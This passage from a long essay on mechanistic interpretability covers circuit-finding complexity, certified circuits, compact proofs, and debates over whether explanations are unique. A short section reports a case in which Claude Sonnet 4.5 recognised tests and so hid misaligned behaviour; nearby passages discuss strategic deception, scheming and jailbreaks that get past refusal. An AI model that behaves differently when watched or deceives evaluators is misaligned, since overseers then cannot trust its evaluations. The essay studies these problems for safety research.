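| Does a working circuit of at most *u* neurons exist for this input? | NP-complete |
| Does one exist that works for all inputs? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |
| How many working circuits of at most *u* neurons exist? | #P-complete for one input, #P-hard for all inputs |
| Do any *k* neurons include at least one from every working circuit? | NP-hard |
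| Does the output on this input survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a set *H*? | coNP-complete, but manageable if *H* is small |
| What is one quasi-minimal circuit for this input? | Easy (polynomial time) |

No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and none exists unless P = NP. Counting solutions, as #P problems require, is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding small circuits remains hard in networks with few layers, and that finding one close to the smallest possible size is also hard.

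Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find by searching for a point where removing one more component breaks the network. If we remove components one by one in any order, such a point must exist, because the network works with none removed and fails with all removed. A binary search finds one among 144 components in about eight tests. But this guarantees only that one component is critical, and the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary.

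Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains why practical search methods have had mixed results. ACDC, for example, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

These results describe the worst case. A particular trained network may have a structure that makes the search easier, and programs for other NP-complete problems often work well in practice. But there is probably no efficient way to count the working circuits in every large network, so we shouldn't expect a general method that proves a circuit is unique by listing all the alternatives.

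Smaller exhaustive checks are still possible. If an investigator suspects that 20 components back one another up, those components have about a million subsets, and testing every subset on one input is feasible in a small network. This would settle how those 20 components behave on that input, but it would not reveal a backup outside the group.

### Stability when the dataset changes

A circuit can also change when researchers search with slightly different prompts or images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this that works with any search method:

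1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Include a component if it reliably appears in more than, say, 95% of runs, and exclude it if it is reliably absent from more than 95%. Otherwise, abstain. The final circuit contains only the included components.

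Suppose a component appears in 95% of runs and someone replaces one image. In 60% of runs, that image was deleted before the search, so those results stay the same. Even if the component vanished from every other run, it would still appear in at least 55% of runs. After two replacements, only 36% of runs would be unaffected, so the component's frequency could fall to 31%. These settings therefore guarantee that the component stays in a majority of runs after one edit, but not after two. For a threshold τ and deletion probability *p*, the number of edits the guarantee covers is the largest whole number *r* for which *p*ʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

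The paper's theorem states that decisions to include or exclude a component don't change within this number of edits, but the proof shows only that the majority doesn't change. This rules out a switch from "included" to "excluded" or the reverse, but a component can still drop out of the circuit. If support for including it fell from 95% to 55%, it would keep its majority but no longer reach the threshold, so the method would abstain and leave it out.

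#### Large guarantees can mean little data

Anani and colleagues report guarantees against up to 59 edits for GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task. They get these guarantees by randomly deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which leaves one prompt on average and none in more than a third of runs. A search that used no data would be stable under any number of edits, so a high number alone is not a sign of a good explanation.

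The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. On the IOI task, the most accurate certified circuit used 13% of the connections and the most accurate ordinary one used 30%, and both were 100% accurate. For a ResNet-101 image classifier, the certified circuits used 34% of the components and were 95% accurate, while ordinary circuits used 70% and were 83% accurate.

The image accuracies are hard to interpret because each circuit is for one class and is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits therefore don't reproduce the network's behaviour on these photographs, though their higher accuracy may be useful for classifying images.

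#### A stable circuit need not be the only one

Anani and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-101 with three ways of scoring components. The most accurate certified circuits from the three contained 34%, 50% and 59% of the components. All three circuits had the same guarantee, so we can't use the certificate to determine which one describes the mechanism.

An OR gate with two inputs shows why. If a search always keeps the same input, that input is certified as included and the other as excluded. If it instead keeps each input in half of the runs, neither reaches the 95% threshold, so the certified circuit contains neither and can't produce the behaviour.

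Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts. They expect the method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on them. They base this expectation on the image search, where reusing calculations means that 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as much computation as one.

### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

The guarantees so far concern which components belong in a circuit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also test what the components compute. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their explanation is that the attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to.

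A *compact proof* uses such an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

For example, Gross and colleagues prove that a transformer of this design gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. Checking only these simpler sequences takes much less work. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

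| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

#### Why length and tightness measure understanding

A proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5, and each unexplained part can change that lead by at most 1. With three unexplained parts, the lead is at least 2, so the network is guaranteed to answer correctly. With eight, the lead could be −3, so the proof has to count the answer as wrong, even if the effects of those parts cancel in practice.

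Explaining more parts of the network makes the guarantee tighter, but an explanation that listed every multiplication would give a proof that takes as long to check as running the network. A short proof with a tight guarantee therefore needs an explanation that is both simple and accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using proof length and tightness to judge any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it.

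Gross and colleagues found some direct evidence for the connection. Several of their proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models in which size was more dominant and the explanation was therefore more accurate.

The guarantee also depends on the mathematical techniques used in the proof. One short proof guaranteed only 35% accuracy until Gross and colleagues split some quantities into an average and a remainder, which raised the guarantee to 70% with about the same amount of computation. This works because the explanation identifies quantities that barely vary, but the researchers still had to devise the technique themselves. A weak guarantee may therefore reflect a shortcoming in the proof rather than in the explanation.

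Small errors are a more serious obstacle in larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately instead of simplifying their product, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

### Two accounts of the same networks

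Compact proofs have played a part in one disagreement, over small networks that learn to multiply elements of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, because doing two in a row always gives one of the 120, and each can be reversed. The network receives two rearrangements and has to predict the result of doing one after the other.

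In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent the rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and type of network and proposed an algorithm based on *cosets*, which are blocks of related elements. The 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place form one coset.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors for the five objects.

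In simplified form, the network gives each vector a height. To score a candidate answer *z* for the inputs *x* and *y*, it in effect applies *z* and undoes *x* and *y*. If *z* is right, every vector ends up where it started. Otherwise some vectors move, and the network subtracts from *z*'s score the total height gained by those that moved up.

Suppose the heights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The right answer has a penalty of 0. If a wrong answer leaves the first two vectors swapped, one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. The network's ReLU neurons count only the rise, so the penalty is 1. The right answer gets the highest score whenever the heights are all different.

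This account explains why both earlier ones seemed right. The network uses the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. But each neuron's response to an input rearrangement depends only on where that rearrangement sends one of the vectors, and the rearrangements that send that vector to the same place form a coset.

#### What decided between them

Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a compact proof. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, calculated the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others, and put an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could differ. Wherever the margin is too large for those differences to overturn, the real network must give the right answer.

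For rearrangements of five objects, the proof ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The earlier explanations alone did not yield a useful guarantee that took less computation than checking every input.

This is good evidence that the earlier accounts left out something important. It isn't conclusive, because Wu and colleagues constructed the proofs for all the accounts, and someone else might get a better guarantee from the older ones. Their own proof also fell short of 95% for more than half the networks. Those networks may work differently, or the proof may be too loose.

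The proof also does not show that the unified account is the only correct one. Another description of the weights that led to the same idealised network could give the same guarantee with the same amount of compute, even if it divided the computation into different steps.

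## Does it matter whether the explanation is unique, and what should researchers claim?

Two explanations can support the same proof and pass the same tests, yet describe different steps. Some researchers take this to mean that nobody has found the mechanism yet. Others think the difference matters only if it affects what we can do with the explanations.

### Can rival explanations coexist?

Méloux and colleagues, who counted tens of thousands of explanations of one XOR network, consider whether having so many is a problem. On the pragmatic view, which they trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is good if it helps us predict or control the network. If several explanations do this equally well, we don't have to choose between them. In the dispute over subspace patching, for example, one defence was that the patches still let researchers predict and control the model.

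They also draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a moving object using velocity and momentum respectively, but predict the same result for every experiment. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can, or should, single out one theory in such cases.

This comparison fits some explanations of networks better than others. We could describe the three-neuron network from the patching discussion in terms of its neurons or their sums and differences, and both descriptions would predict the same output under any intervention. The two spam filters give the same answer on every message, but we can tell them apart by experimenting on their intermediate steps. Two explanations are equivalent in the physicists' sense only if they also predict the same results for interventions like these.

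In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing for different purposes. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Similarly, a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several, and Williams and colleagues doubt that either version must be the correct one. They would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

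Pluralism explains how a coarse account and a detailed one can both be right, but it doesn't help when two accounts conflict about the same step, such as whether the spam filter computes M or computes P and Q.

### Is there a fact to find?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs on its learned representations, so a faithful explanation has something definite to match. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's. This is stricter than the faithfulness scores in circuit studies, which compare only outputs. If a spam filter computes M, an explanation based on P and Q gets every output right but predicts the wrong intermediate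 values.

Under this definition, an explanation can be right or wrong, but the evidence may still fit more than one, because the match depends on how we translate activations into the explanation's terms. The XOR neuron, for example, matches "not both" under one threshold and "neither" under another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose. They suggest that a fairly rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system may require a much more precise one.

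### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, tests, run on current models, that stand in for the real goal.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared a pair of prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, and the Google DeepMind team concludes that useful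 work doesn't require deep understanding.

The team says that ambitious work, including its own, has made disappointing progress. Dictionaries still have large errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of ablations hard to interpret. The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it is willing to ignore the tail if the clear structure is useful enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that this means giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but says that making advanced AI go well doesn't require it.

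The Sonnet example still depends on a claim about mechanism. The direction that researchers subtracted might also represent concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The team mentions this possibility in a footnote and doubts that it happened. We can steer the model without settling the question, but we would need to settle it before treating 8% as an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

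Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. The Google DeepMind team itself notes that a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team's solution is to keep looking for ways in which performance on the proxy and the goal could differ. Joshi and colleagues want something similar, but they would also have researchers state the conditions under which a result should carry over.

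Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the pragmatic turn. Gao argues that understanding is most valuable when behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, for instance when a model may be scheming. Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to remain useful as AI systems change. As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the IOI task. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. But the smaller circuits come from models that Gao and colleagues trained to be sparse, so they don't show that ordinary models have equally simple circuits. Gao also says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures the field can devise.

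### Different purposes need different explanations

How much of a mechanism researchers need to identify depends on their purpose. They can turn a behaviour on using one route that works, but to turn it off reliably they have to find every route. The spam filter has two routes, one through M and the other through P and Q. Forcing M to 1 makes the filter flag everything, so researchers who want that don't need to know about the second route. But forcing M to 0 won't stop it from flagging links from unknown senders, because P and Q will still trigger the flag.

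Joshi and colleagues propose that tasks also differ in how well a method must separate a network's concepts:

| Task | Separation required |
|---|---|
| Sorting activations into two classes | None, since any reversible linear mixture of the concepts will do |
| Steering | Related concepts can be mixed with one another, but not with unrelated ones |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Every concept has to be separate |

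They treat this as a starting point and ask researchers to find out how much separation each task needs in practice. None of these tasks requires explaining everything else the network does.

Ruling out an unwanted mechanism does require such an account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers can't predict harmful behaviours from models they don't understand, and so "struggle to rule them out". In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks how anyone could prove that a model has no circuits for deception. An investigator who finds none may have missed them, and it's unclear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough. A comment on Gao's post similarly argues that answering a question about a model perfectly would require showing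 that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer.

Such a proof needs completeness and scope, but not uniqueness. If two complete accounts of the spam filter divided its computation into different steps, we could use either to check for unwanted routes. A unique account that covered only the tested messages would not be enough, because another route might be active only on untested messages.

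One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if we understood 99.9% of a model, we could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. We would then need to show only that the understood part works well enough alone, not that the original contains nothing else. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the small parts of models they cover. A further reply warned that unwanted information could survive in the exact values of the features, or emerge from combinations of parts that each make sense separately.

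### What each kind of evidence supports

Whatever the purpose, researchers can avoid claiming more than they have shown. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. They use Pearl's three levels of causal questions, described earlier.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer predict whether the model refuses | We can read refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
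| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change to the activations would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

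An investigator can get evidence of the third kind by rerunning the prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to determine what would have happened if the model had, for example, recognised the request as harmful, because the investigator has to know which activations represent this recognition and what to hold fixed.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the exact quantity they are estimating (the *estimand*), the interventions they allow, and the explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. For refusal, the estimand might be the change in the refusal rate on a given set of prompts when researchers replace one layer's activations with fixed values.

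This doesn't commit Joshi and colleagues to a single true explanation. They compare equivalent explanations to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry with different numbers, and say that identification recovers what the equivalent explanations have in common. They therefore agree with the pragmatic view that several explanations can be equally good, but differ from it in wanting to know in advance when a useful explanation will stop working.

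#### Do published claims go too far?

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of evidence each paper's method provides with the level its wording suggests. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. In one common mismatch, a patching experiment supported a claim about an intervention, but the paper referred to "the circuit".

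The result depends on how Joshi and colleagues assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to the three levels, and they acknowledge that some researchers may use these words by convention. It therefore doesn't show that half of the claims are wrong, or even that their authors meant the stronger reading. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings. The main annotator was also less confident about the claims with the largest mismatches (4.0 on average, compared with 4.9 for claims with no mismatch), but this may mean little because annotators' confidence ratings agreed with one another at close to chance level.

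### Should papers have to list their assumptions?

Lin and Liu propose a formal rule. Economists who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions that connect their data to that effect, and Lin and Liu think interpretability researchers should do the same. They list the main assumptions behind four methods:

| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for every causal pathway. Patching doesn't activate dormant pathways. The measure of behaviour captures the property of interest. |
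| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's true features and includes all those that matter. Each feature has one meaning and can't be broken down further. |
| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention. The search finds real matches and not statistical accidents. |
| Probing with ablation | The concept is located in a few neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept. |

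Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt several of these assumptions. For instance, many dictionary features break down into parts, and non-linear maps can match an algorithm to a network that can't do the task. Researchers who listed their assumptions would therefore often have to weaken their claims.

#### The audits

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known, hand-picked papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. None included a test that Lin and Liu thought could have proved a key assumption false. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes, and three more did so partially. The other two did not, and they were mainly about how such scores can mislead. Only one person coded the papers.

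In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated sections. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text contains such a section. Lin and Liu say this audit covers only what readers see first, yet they call the absence of dedicated sections their most robust finding. The evidence for that finding comes mainly from the ten papers.

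The two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used scores in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. When someone else recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the stricter of these codings was even lower, with kappas of 0.08 on disclosure and 0.25 on the use of scores. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement over disclosure supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. But it could also mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

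The audit also undervalues some work that tests an important assumption without devoting a titled section to it. Lin and Liu criticize Wang and colleagues' IOI study for never engaging with the worry that patching may activate parallel pathways. But the study came out before the paper that Lin and Liu cite for this worry, and it did look for backup heads and report that its own circuit failed a completeness test.

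#### The disclosure rule

Lin and Liu would require papers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
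5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

One of the three objections they consider is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so researchers can still describe their results without such language. But this could encourage researchers to replace "causes" with a vaguer word such as "encodes", which many readers would still understand causally.

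Another objection is that the field is too young for formal requirements. Lin and Liu reply that they only ask researchers to state what their experiments already assume, not to adopt a particular theory of causation. This seems reasonable, since it is hard to explain what an experiment shows without being able to state its assumptions.

The third objection is that the sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest telling reviewers to look for real tests, and they provide templates for each method. Templates could make the problem worse, though, because anyone can copy the sentence "we assume that the circuit is complete". The fourth requirement is the best protection against this, but a paper could meet it by describing possible counterevidence without testing anything.

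The rule would separate two claims in the IOI study. The first, that the circuit's measured faithfulness is 87% on a particular set of sentences, doesn't require the circuit to be unique or complete. The second, that the 26 heads are *the* circuit for the task, assumes completeness.
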